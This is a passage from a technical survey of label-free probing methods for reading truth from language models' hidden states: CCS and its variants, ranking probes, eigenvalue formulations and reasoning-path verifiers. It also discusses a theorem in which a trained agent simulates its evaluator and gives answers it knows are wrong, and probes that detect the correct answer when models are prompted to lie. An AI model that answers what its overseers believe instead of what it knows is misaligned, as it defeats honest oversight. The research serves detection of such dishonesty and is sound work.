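The argument also applies to the exactly-one-true constraint. For any rule that picks one option per question, a probe that outputs 1 for that option and 0 for the others has outputs that sum to one and zero entropy, the lowest possible. One such rule is to pick the option that Alice prefers. If Alice thinks that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a probe for her opinion marks Sydney as true and Canberra as false, and it satisfies the constraint just as well as a probe for the truth does.

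The constraints leave imperfect probes undetermined in the same way. Swapping the outputs of two options within a question changes neither the sum nor the entropy of the outputs, so four different outputs can be assigned to the four options in 24 ways with the same loss.

Other constraints don't exclude Alice as long as her opinions are coherent. If she thinks a quantity is 34, her answers to threshold questions are monotone, whatever the quantity really is. If she ranks countries by size, her ranking is transitive. In general, the claims that are true in any one possible world satisfy all the probability axioms, so the axioms don't identify the actual world.

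### Can more constraints single out truth?

One reply is that truth may satisfy more constraints than its rivals do, which is convincing when the rivals are arbitrary features. If random words decided the answers to ten threshold questions about one quantity, the answers would be monotone only about once in 93 attempts. Real people also contradict themselves, so a large enough set of related claims might penalise a probe that tracks one person's beliefs. But a model makes mistakes too, and it may well represent an idealised expert whose views are more coherent than its own. Farquhar and colleagues expect further constraints to remove distractors like the random words but not simulated beliefs, because anything that represents an agent's beliefs will tend to be consistent.

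Burns suggested that only a few truth-like features would remain, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

The number of rival viewpoints may matter less than where they disagree. If they disagree on questions people can check, five known yes-no answers to suitable questions are enough to pick one viewpoint out of twenty. But a careful human judge answers all the checkable questions correctly, so no number of known answers can separate the judge's beliefs from the truth.

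### Removing rivals by clustering

Another approach is to remove distracting features before training the probe. This requires knowing how those features can satisfy negation consistency. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same random word, so a feature for "banana" alone cannot give them opposite scores.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "banana". If the difference between "positive" and "negative" is not quite the same in banana prompts as in shed prompts, the usual normalisation over the whole dataset leaves a remainder that points one way in banana pairs and the other way in shed pairs. This remainder gives the two texts in each pair opposite scores, which is all the CCS loss requires.

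Cluster-Norm averages the two hidden states of each pair, sorts these averages into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. Banana pairs and shed pairs should fall into different clusters, so the remainder disappears. The difference between true and false texts should survive, because each pair contains one of each and the difference cancels in the average, where it can't affect the clustering. The method relies on this cancellation, which, according to the paper, seems to hold in practice and may need more study.

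The table gives accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering recovers much of the lost accuracy when the distractor appears in the prompt, but it cannot remove the beliefs of a human judge. Each pair contains one text that the judge believes and one that the judge rejects, so the judge's beliefs cancel in the average, as truth does, and clustering removes neither. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. On a set of true and false statements, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful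 professor. With clustering, the figures were 65% and 76%.

### Contrast pairs do most of the work

The contrast pairs account for most of the success of CCS. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues also applied PCA, which has no consistency loss, to the differences between the two vectors in each pair. PCA averaged 69.2% accuracy, only two points below CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* adds that CCS and PCA agree on individual questions more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would.

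The formula for variance explains why. Let X be the score of the "yes" text along some direction in the hidden states, and Y the score of the "no" text. After normalisation, both have an average of zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance, so it rewards both properties without any loss term for them. Schouten and Bloem take this further by defining consistency in relative terms, which lets them find the directions by solving an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra.

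Choosing texts that differ only in which answer they assert may do more to extend the method beyond yes-no questions than adding a better constraint to the loss. No constraint on the outputs can guarantee that truth is the most prominent difference between the texts.

### An impossibility theorem for questions of any kind

These arguments concern particular losses and kinds of question. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result about training a system to answer truthfully. In their setting, a question can ask for the value of any variable in the system's environment, whether that value is a number, a category, or a yes or no.

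The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives reports with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about the temperature. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the reporter may be able to infer it. The developers cannot check an answer about sunshine, and the training reward cannot depend directly on sunshine.

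Friedl and colleagues represent the environment as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A change in conditions alters how one or more variables behave. For example, a wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under every such change. If the reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable reporter stops relying on the jammed gauge and infers the wind from its other information.

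The agent also has its own model of the environment, which may differ from reality. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to the agent's model and observations:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

If the reporter assigns a probability of 0.6 to sunshine and 0.2 each to rain and fog, the honest answer is "sunshine", even if it is raining. Honesty differs from truthfulness, which requires the answer to be correct. The two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations determine the correct answer, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

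Rewards come from an evaluator, and the evaluator can be wrong. If it makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will reproduce them, because that earns the most reward. The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator believes.

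1. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the two goals favour exactly the same behaviour.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the evaluator's answer under all conditions and does so perfectly. In training, it earns as much reward as an honest agent.
3. A training method that has no preference among robustly capable agents may therefore produce either of them.
4. Under conditions in which the evaluator is wrong, the agent from step 2 gives the wrong answer, although its own model of the environment contains the right one.

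Suppose the evaluator infers sunshine from warm, dry weather, and this works for every weather station in the training data. In a hotter country, many warm, dry days may be overcast. On those days an honest reporter would answer "overcast" and a simulator of the evaluator would answer "sunny", but nothing in training distinguished the two. This is ARC's contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator in mathematical form. The proof does not depend on how many possible answers a question has, so asking for a number instead of a yes or no does not avoid the problem.

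The impossibility result covers only training strategies that depend solely on how the agent behaves, including those with perfect feedback throughout training. It shows that no such strategy can guarantee an honest agent, but not how often training would produce a dishonest one. The theorem would not apply to a strategy that favoured honest agents for some other reason, such as their simplicity.

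Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between different concepts. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about causes, such as why a bridge collapsed.

Methods that inspect a model's internals remain an option, and Friedl and colleagues list training with feedback from such methods as future work. Reading hidden states does not by itself avoid the problem, because known answers alone are not enough to distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for the evaluator's beliefs. Choosing between them has to depend on something else about the probe, such as which part of the computation it reads or how the model uses that part.

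### When a decoded quantity is a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something in a model's hidden states as a belief, all of which can be met to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It is not sufficient, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable test set. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested supervised probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

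*Coherence* means that the decoded values roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combinations of claims. It can be tested without an answer key, for example on the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But coherence alone is not enough, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" may satisfy it too.

*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works across subjects. It fails if a direction in the hidden states means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity: the direction that separates true from false seems to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that in models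 such as Google's Gemma 3, representations of factuality can shift during a conversation about a topic such as chakras, so a probe that worked at the start may not work at the end.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in a way that suits a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the model's hidden states. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to somebody who wants to stay dry. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

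A probe could predict truth accurately, coherently and in every subject, yet read a direction that plays no part in the model's output, so that changing the hidden states along that direction leaves every answer the same. The probe meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, so what it reads is less belief-like, though it is still information that the model holds. Someone could use the probe to find out an unemployment rate, but not to show that the model lied about the rate, because the model may never have used the information when it answered. One failed intervention would not prove that the model didn't use the information, since it might keep the same information in several places.

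The beliefs of a human judge are harder to rule out. They are accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, and may be uniform, and a model that predicts human writing certainly has a use for them. Only a demanding test of use could exclude them. Researchers would have to change the representation and check whether the model then acts as if the fact itself had changed, in tasks where success depends on the fact and not on what people think. Herrmann and Levinstein write that comprehensive tests of use do not yet exist, because nobody understands in general how a model turns its beliefs into output.

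In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) similarly distinguishes theories of mental content that look at what causes a state from those that look at what the state causes. The unused truth direction could represent truth under the first kind of theory but not the second. Many philosophers now think that an adequate theory needs to consider both causes and effects. Probes rely mainly on correlation, but researchers can add interventions. In a model of the board game Othello, they changed the hidden states so that a black tile on one square read as white, and the model then made moves that suited a white tile.

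Chalmers's larger proposal is *thought logging*, a system that would record an AI's attitudes to arbitrary propositions over time. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, followed by a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or important attitudes.

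Such a log would have to separate attitudes as well as propositions. The model could judge that the review is positive, suppose it for the sake of argument or, in the film-review experiments, represent Alice as thinking it. A probe that outputs one number for the proposition does not distinguish these cases.

Current probes are also far from open-ended, since each proposition usually needs its own probe. Chalmers describes a partial advance in which researchers trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name belongs with which country. With these three probes, the researchers can detect the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without training a separate probe for it, but the method covers only the kinds of things and relations they chose in advance.

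## Label-free probes on multiple-choice and ranking tasks

Multiple-choice questions seem the easiest step beyond yes-no questions, because the CCS loss can require that exactly one option be true instead of requiring consistency between a statement and its negation. Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer tried this in *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a 2023 student project at Stanford University. They turned each question into four texts, one per option. Each text contains the question and all four options, then ends with a sentence naming that option's letter as the correct answer. The probe assigns each text a probability and picks the option whose text has the highest.

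### Four options, one of them true

The loss for a question has a sum-to-one term and a squared entropy term:

(1 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄)² + H², where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

With both terms, the uninformative output of 0.25 for every option has a loss of 1.92. Outputting zero for every option makes the entropy term 0 but the sum term 1. The loss is zero only when one option gets 1 and the others get 0. The students also normalised the hidden states separately for each letter, which stops a linear probe from reaching a low loss by always choosing "A".

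The experiments used four datasets of exam and common-sense questions, on which guessing scores 25%. With GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the label-free probe averaged 23.3% and a supervised probe 26.8%. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, the label-free probe averaged 25.9% across six small models and the supervised probe 29.6%. When even a supervised probe barely beats guessing, the hidden states may not hold the answers in a form a linear probe can read, so most of these runs do not test the constraint.

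A version of DeBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence entails another allows a fairer test of the label-free probe, because a supervised probe shows that the model contains information about the correct answers. With 1,000 examples from RACE, the supervised probe reached 43.6% and the label-free probe reached 32.0%. With 5,000 examples, the supervised score rose to 51.2% and the label-free score fell to 27.6%, which suggests that the label-free loss mostly missed the information.

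Tuning raised the label-free score to 36.2%, the highest in the project's detailed tables. The abstract reports 43.6% and a comparison with other systems gives 43.2%, but the detailed tables list 43.6% only as a score of the supervised probe. Even the 36.2% is unreliable, because the students picked the settings by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, and ran each experiment only twice. Keeping the lowest-loss probe from 10 random starts gave 35.6%, while 15 starts gave 26.4% and 25 gave 36.2%. Another table lists 28.4% for what appear to be the same settings as the 36.2%. With 250 test questions, a score at chance level has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the best result probably isn't pure luck, but the method is too unstable for small differences to mean much.

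Zancaneli and colleagues also ran ordinary CCS on each option separately, using texts stating that the correct answer is or is not "A", and chose the option with the highest probability. This scored 29.6%, against 36.2% for the version that links the options. The difference is in the expected direction, but confirming it would take a larger model and many more runs. The sum-to-one term alone scored 20.4%, which is unsurprising because assigning 0.25 to every option satisfies it.

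The answer letters may be part of the reason label-free probes struggle with multiple-choice questions. "B" is right in one question and wrong in the next, so the model has to look up what "B" stands for before the letter's hidden state can reflect whether the answer is correct. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) write in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* that CCS and their own variant of it both do worse on such questions than on tasks where each label always means the same thing. They replace arbitrary labels with short descriptions, such as "good weather" and "bad weather", but this works only when the same descriptions fit every example.

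Their probe also drops the consistency loss. It passes the two scores through a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs always sum to one. Softmax works for any number of options. But a constraint that every probe satisfies automatically can't help choose among probes, so the choice depends on the rest of the loss and on which features stand out in the hidden states.

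### Contrast-Consistent Ranking

Ranking tasks don't need arbitrary letters to stand for the items, because the text can include the items' names. Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR), the method of Stoehr and colleagues, trains a probe on the same list it has to rank. This is legitimate because the training uses no labels.

The pairwise version uses questions such as "Is Russia larger than Brazil?", adds "Yes" or "No" to each, and applies the CCS loss unchanged. Each item gets a point for every comparison it wins, and the points determine the ranking. The drawback is the compute required, since ten items make 90 ordered pairs and the language model has to process two texts for each.

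The pointwise version needs only one text per item, such as "The size of Russia is" followed by a blank. The probe turns the hidden state at the blank into a score s between 0 and 1. Here the CCS loss fits badly. It asks the scores in every pair to sum to one, and with three or more items that is possible only if all of them are 0.5. Stoehr and colleagues therefore adapted two standard ranking losses. The margin loss for items A and B is

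min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

with m set to 0.2. It is zero when the scores are at least 0.2 apart, whichever is higher, and otherwise equals the missing distance. The probe must separate the two items clearly but is free to choose their order. Scores between 0 and 1 leave room for at most six items at this spacing, so longer lists always incur some loss.

The triplet loss compares distances. For a third item C, write d(C, A) for the distance between the scores of C and A:

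min( max(0, d(C, A) − d(C, B) + m), max(0, d(C, B) − d(C, A) + m) )

This is zero when C is at least 0.2 closer to one of the two items than to the other. An extra margin keeps C from collapsing onto the nearer item.

Suppose a probe scores four countries by area and gives Russia 0.9, Brazil 0.7, India 0.4 and Japan 0.1. Every pair is at least 0.2 apart, so the margin loss is zero. But India's score is 0.3 away from both Brazil's and Japan's, which adds 0.2 to the triplet loss. Evenly spaced scores always incur such a penalty, so the triplet loss favours lists with clusters and gaps.

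The listwise version uses the ordinal-regression probe, which has one set of weights and a separate constant for each threshold. A correct probe gives these outputs:

| Country | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The consistency term penalises any gap between the column totals and 4, 3, 2, 1. If the probe gave India the same rank as Brazil, the third column would total 3, one more than its target. A probe could also reach the right totals without ranking the countries, by outputting 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for each one. The confidence term rules this out by penalising each output by its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Those outputs get a penalty of 1 per country, or 4 in all, while the outputs in the table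 get a penalty of 0.

Swapping the rows for Russia and Japan also leaves the loss at zero. In fact, all 24 orders of the four countries have zero loss, and a linear probe can usually produce any of them. This is because the hidden states of the small models in this study have 768 numbers, and a linear probe can almost always give four such points any four scores. On a single list, then, any clear order minimises the loss, whether or not it is correct, and the order the probe learns depends on which directions training tends to find.

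No version of CCR uses transitivity to find the right direction. Only the pairwise loss could penalise circular comparisons, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, but it doesn't check for them, so whether this would help is untested.

### How well the rankings came out

Stoehr and colleagues evaluated CCR on six datasets, discarding lists with ties or fewer than four items. Three datasets require facts about the world. They contain two handmade lists, 38 lists of adjectives ordered by intensity, and 69 lists of items such as countries ordered by size or mountains ordered by height. For the other three, the necessary information is in the prompt. They contain two more handmade lists, 805 sets of reviews to order by how favourable they are, and 362 news passages whose people and organisations the model must order by importance.

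Stoehr and colleagues tested the probes on DeBERTa (100 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and MPT-7B (seven billion). For comparison, they also prompted the models for rankings in three ways: comparing pairs of items, scoring each item from 0 to 10, and choosing the next item from those remaining. On average, CCR beat prompting on the two small models, and the version with the triplet loss did best. On MPT-7B the gap narrowed, and they describe CCR as at least on a par with prompting. They suggest that prompting improved because the larger model reasons better.

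A further experiment trained each probe on some lists and tested it on others. This is stronger evidence than the main result, because a probe can no longer fit an arbitrary order to a handful of points. CCR was not far behind supervised probes, and it transferred best between similar lists, such as sets of adjectives. The lists therefore seem to share some direction for "more" and "less". Stoehr and colleagues argue that CCR is less likely to pick up the wrong salient feature because it aims for good rankings. That is reasonable if somebody can check the rankings. Otherwise, a direction for how famous a country is could be mistaken for a direction for size. A useful test would rank the same countries by area and by unemployment rate, since fame cannot produce both orders. The paper's lists include both criteria, but it reports results by dataset rather than by criterion.

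The scoring also makes the results look better than they are. A CCR probe does not determine which end of its scale is high, so the researchers reverse a predicted order whenever that improves its score. Pairwise accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and random orders average 69% for four items and about 60% for ten. In the four-item case there are six pairs and 24 possible orders. After the better direction is chosen, two of those orders get all six pairs right, six get five, ten get four and six get three.

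The effect is just as strong on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that Stoehr and colleagues present with zero as the baseline. For random orders of four items, tau averages zero, but its absolute value averages 0.39. Choosing the better direction matters less in ordinary CCS, because one choice covers the whole test set. Random answers to 250 yes-no questions would score about 52.5% after that choice. The same rule applies to prompting, so it inflates the scores of both methods. But a correct answer to a pairwise prompt identifies the larger item, which includes the direction that the probe leaves open.

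### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

The dependence on random starting weights, which made the multiple-choice results hard to interpret, is avoidable. Schouten and Bloem reformulated CCS so that a standard calculation gives the answer in one step. For a given direction in the hidden states, let s⁺ and s⁻ be the centred scores of the two texts in a pair. Negation consistency requires s⁺ = −s⁻. Any direction along which the hidden states barely vary nearly satisfies this, since both scores are close to zero, so consistency means something only relative to the size of the scores. Schouten and Bloem therefore compare the variation in the differences with the variation in the scores themselves:

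Σ (s⁺ − s⁻)² − Σ ((s⁺)² + (s⁻)²) = −2 Σ s⁺s⁻

A pair with scores 2 and −2 adds 8 to this quantity, and one with 0.1 and −0.1 adds 0.02. A pair with scores 3 and 0 adds nothing, though it would add 9 under PCA on the differences. The direction that maximises the sum is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the hidden states, and its eigenvalue measures how much contrast the direction captures. A second version divides by the variation instead of subtracting it.

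On Llama-2-7b, both versions scored almost the same as CCS wherever CCS was reliable. Where CCS depended on its starting point, they mostly scored between its worst and best runs. For example, on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts, and the subtracting version scored 82%. The subtracting version also outperformed PCA when the probes read the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself. It scored 99% on statements about cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, while PCA scored 51% and 53%. PCA probably picked directions with a lot of variation and little contrast. VINC-S, an earlier method from EleutherAI, also has a direct solution and adds a term for paraphrases.

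The eigenvalues also help diagnose bad data. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the largest eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. On COPA, a set of two-choice questions about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out, and the first eigenvector was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this eigenvector tracked whether an answer describes something pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", it put "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second eigenvector was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best CCS run, but they needed known answers to establish that it was the one to use.

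The reformulation can handle several yes-no properties at once, but it does not extend to one question with several answers. Schouten and Bloem took four statements about each city, naming the right or wrong country with or without "not", and formed all six pairs. The three leading directions captured whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains a "not".

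A similar method could handle four options, but it would lose the one advantage that the exactly-one-true constraint has over negation, which is that the constraint can identify which end of the scale means true. The method requires scores that sum to zero and vary a lot. A score of 3 for the correct option and −1 for each of the others meets this requirement, but so do −3, 1, 1, 1 and two high scores with two low ones. The method relies on squares and products of scores, which don't change when every score changes sign.

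### Contrasting the options within a question

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gets much better multiple-choice results without a consistency loss. The model reads the question once with all its options, and the probe takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. This avoids the letter problem because the probe reads the text of the answer. Subtracting the average of the four vectors from each one removes whatever the options share, such as the topic. The label-free version then applies PCA to the centred vectors and chooses the option with the highest score along one component. With two options, this is the same as PCA on contrast pairs.

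On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the label-free direction was 81.2% accurate and a supervised one 82.5%. The figures were 88.9% and 89.8% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 78.8% and 85.4% on questions about cyberattacks. Guessing would give 25%. These scores are far above the student project's, but Dingeto's models are also much stronger, and the main one is Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters.

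These results concern questions that the model answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way, so they are not evidence that it knows more than its answers show. On questions the models didn't know, even the supervised direction found the right option only 28% to 40% of the time across eight models. The method is useful when a model could give the right answer but doesn't. When the eight models were prompted to answer wrongly, the supervised direction still found the right option in 70% to 87% of cases.

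There is also some evidence that the model uses the information this probe detects. Adding the supervised direction to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* reports that removing the probe's direction at every layer left the models' judgments on pairwise comparisons almost unchanged. The two experiments measure different things, since a model can respond to a direction without depending on it. Dingeto's own removal experiment also did not show that the direction was necessary.

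### Probes against prompting

Reading hidden states adds little if a label-free probe only recovers what a better prompt would produce. *Representation Engineering* (2023) compares a label-free probe with two ways of using the outputs of Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, where the model must pick the one true answer from several tempting ones. The probe applies PCA to differences between the hidden states of question-and-answer texts. The table shows the comparison.

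| Parameters | Most probable answer | Model rates each answer's truthfulness | Label-free direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The range in the last column comes from three sets of training examples. On the largest model, the probe gained up to 40 points over the standard method, but asking the model to rate each answer gained 29 points without the probe. Much of the apparent gap between what the model knew and what it answered therefore came from how the answers were scored.

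The narrowing that Stoehr and colleagues saw with size is not a general pattern. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters on judging which of two summaries, stories or answers is better. Label-free PCA probes agreed with the reference answers more often than prompting did for every model except the smallest. A probe on a small model nearly always did better than prompting much larger models from the same family. The prompting was fairly careful because it averaged over both orders of the two texts. But the reference answers for the summaries and stories were human raters' preferences, so a probe that detects what people would like suits those tasks but doesn't help with questions that people misjudge.

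None of these comparisons let the model reason in writing before it answered. The prompting scores come from the probabilities of a few permitted words. This method is quick and easy to compare with a probe, but it understates what a strong model can do on a hard question. The experiments support using label-free probes with small models and quick judgments. They don't test whether such a probe would still beat a current model that works through the question first.

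### Where the labels come back in

Most of these methods use some labels after training. *Representation Engineering* used 5 to 25 labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign for TruthfulQA. Dingeto used labels to pick the PCA component, and the choice of layer is just as important. In Gemma 2's early layers, the supervised direction was no more accurate on known questions than on unknown ones. Its accuracy on known questions reached 85% at layer 24, then fell back towards the level for unknown questions near the output. The label-free direction also saves little labelling, because ten questions that the model was known to answer correctly were enough to fit a supervised direction with 82% accuracy.

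Scoville and colleagues regard CCS as semi-supervised because it needs labels to choose its direction. To avoid this, they briefly train the probe on the hidden states of the label words alone, with "negative" as 0 and "positive" as 1, before the label-free training. This usually gives the final probe the right orientation, though they note that it sometimes fails. The method depends on labels that have a meaning of their own, so it would not help with options called "A" and "B".

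The texts given to a label-free probe can still contain supervision. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that writing a pair of statements that differ in truth, such as one naming the right capital and one naming a wrong capital, requires knowing which is correct, even though the probe is never told which one that is. The same applies to exam questions, because their writers supplied one right option and several wrong ones. Yes-no pairs avoid the problem because writing them doesn't require knowing the answer.

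## Reading the correctness of long reasoning

A language model can supply its own answer options for an open question by solving it several times. LoVer is a label-free probe that scores these written solutions, called reasoning paths, and uses the scores to choose a final answer. Wang and colleagues first presented it at the ACL conference in July 2025, and the version they posted in 2026 has the same main results.

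### Three constraints on sampled solutions

To get varied paths, Wang and colleagues start one solution from each of the model's N most probable first tokens and take the most probable token at every later step. They make two copies of each path, one ending in "This is a true answer." and the other in "This is a false answer." The probe, a small neural network, takes the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer as input and outputs pᵢ⁺ for the "true" copy of path i and pᵢ⁻ for the "false" copy.

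The training loss has three parts. One is the CCS loss, summed over all paths:

negation loss = Σ (pᵢ⁺ + pᵢ⁻ − 1)² + Σ min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)²

Another requires equal outputs for any two paths i and j that end in the same final answer:

equal-answer loss = Σ (pᵢ⁺ − pⱼ⁺)² + Σ (pᵢ⁻ − pⱼ⁻)²

The last part requires exactly one of the M different answers to be true. It draws one path at random for each answer, so that an answer counts once however many paths reach it:

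one-answer loss = (p₁⁺ + … + p_M⁺ − 1)² + H

H is the same entropy term as for multiple-choice options, here computed from the drawn outputs.

Suppose a model solves a word problem five times and reaches three different answers. The score in the last column is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

| Path | Final answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
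| 3 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Only path 4 violates negation consistency, which adds 0.01 to the loss, and the confidence term adds 0.60. For the three paths that end in 12, the squared differences in p⁺ are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01. The formula counts each pair in both orders and does the same for p⁻, so the equal-answer loss is 0.24. If path 1 is drawn for the answer 12 during training, the three outputs for the one-answer loss are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. They sum to 1.4, which gives a penalty of 0.16, and their entropy is 0.88.

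The total loss would be zero if the probe marked every path to one answer as true and every other path as false. The ten outputs can form 1,024 patterns of true and false, and only three of these have zero loss, one for each answer. As with other consistency constraints, the loss does not show which of the three is right.

LoVer chooses an answer by combining the scores of the paths that reach each candidate. Taking the maximum selects 15, with a score of 0.75. Taking the sum selects 12, because 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. A majority vote, which ignores the probe and counts paths, also selects 12.

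When all paths agree, there is only one answer, and the one-answer loss becomes (p⁺ − 1)². Training then pushes the probe to mark that answer as true. Such questions help settle which end of the probe's scale means true, but they also train the probe to accept any mistake the model makes consistently.

The one-answer loss assumes that a right answer is among the samples. In support, Wang and colleagues report that ten samples included a right answer for 91.43% of GSM8K problems. But LoVer's accuracy on GSM8K with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is also exactly 91.43%, and a supervised version of the probe scored 92.11%. A method that chooses among samples cannot be right more often than the samples include a right answer, so the figure for the samples must come from another model or another set of samples, unless it is a mistake. The assumption is also less safe on harder problems. On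 iGSM, a synthetic set of arithmetic problems, even the supervised probe never exceeded 55%.

### How much comes from the vote

The table compares LoVer with a majority vote over the same paths and with the same network trained on correct labels. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and the HotpotQA questions here are all yes-no.

| Model | Dataset | Majority vote | LoVer, maximum | LoVer, sum | Supervised |
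|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 43.8 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B | iGSM | 34.5 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 44.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 76.9 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 41.1 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 41.9 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 76.0 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama-8B | iGSM | 39.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama-8B | HotpotQA | 81.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 50.6 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
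| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 89.5 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-7B | iGSM | 51.0 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen-7B | HotpotQA | 83.4 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen-7B | MMLU-Pro | 57.0 | 59.3 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

Summed scores beat the vote by 3.3 points on average. The vote did better with Qwen-7B on HotpotQA, by three questions out of 458, although the paper's text says summed scores had the highest accuracy in every scenario. LoVer reaches 97% of the supervised level by the averages in the table, and 95% according to the abstract. Either figure is less impressive than it sounds because the vote alone reaches 92%.

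A sum also counts how often an answer occurs, so if the probe gave every path the same score, summing would reproduce the majority vote. Taking the maximum instead removes the count, and the results are much weaker. With the maximum, the probe does better than the vote for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (50.4% against 43.8%) but worse for Llama-8B (70.6% against 76.0%). Over the twelve rows, it does better in four, one of them by 0.04 points, ties in one and does worse in seven. Its average is 59.1%, compared with 60.3% for the vote.

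Even the win with Mistral-7B depends on the layer. Layer 20 of 32 gave 50.4%, while the other four layers that Wang and colleagues tried gave between 32% and 39%, all below the vote. Choosing layer 20 for its accuracy requires an answer key.

Using the maximum is a harsh test, though, because a single path with a mistakenly high score decides the outcome. Averaging the scores for each answer would also remove the effect of how many paths reach it, without this weakness, but the paper doesn't report trying this. The probe does seem to add information beyond the count, since summed scores beat the vote by at least eight points at all five layers. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, which are likely when a weak model gives many different answers.

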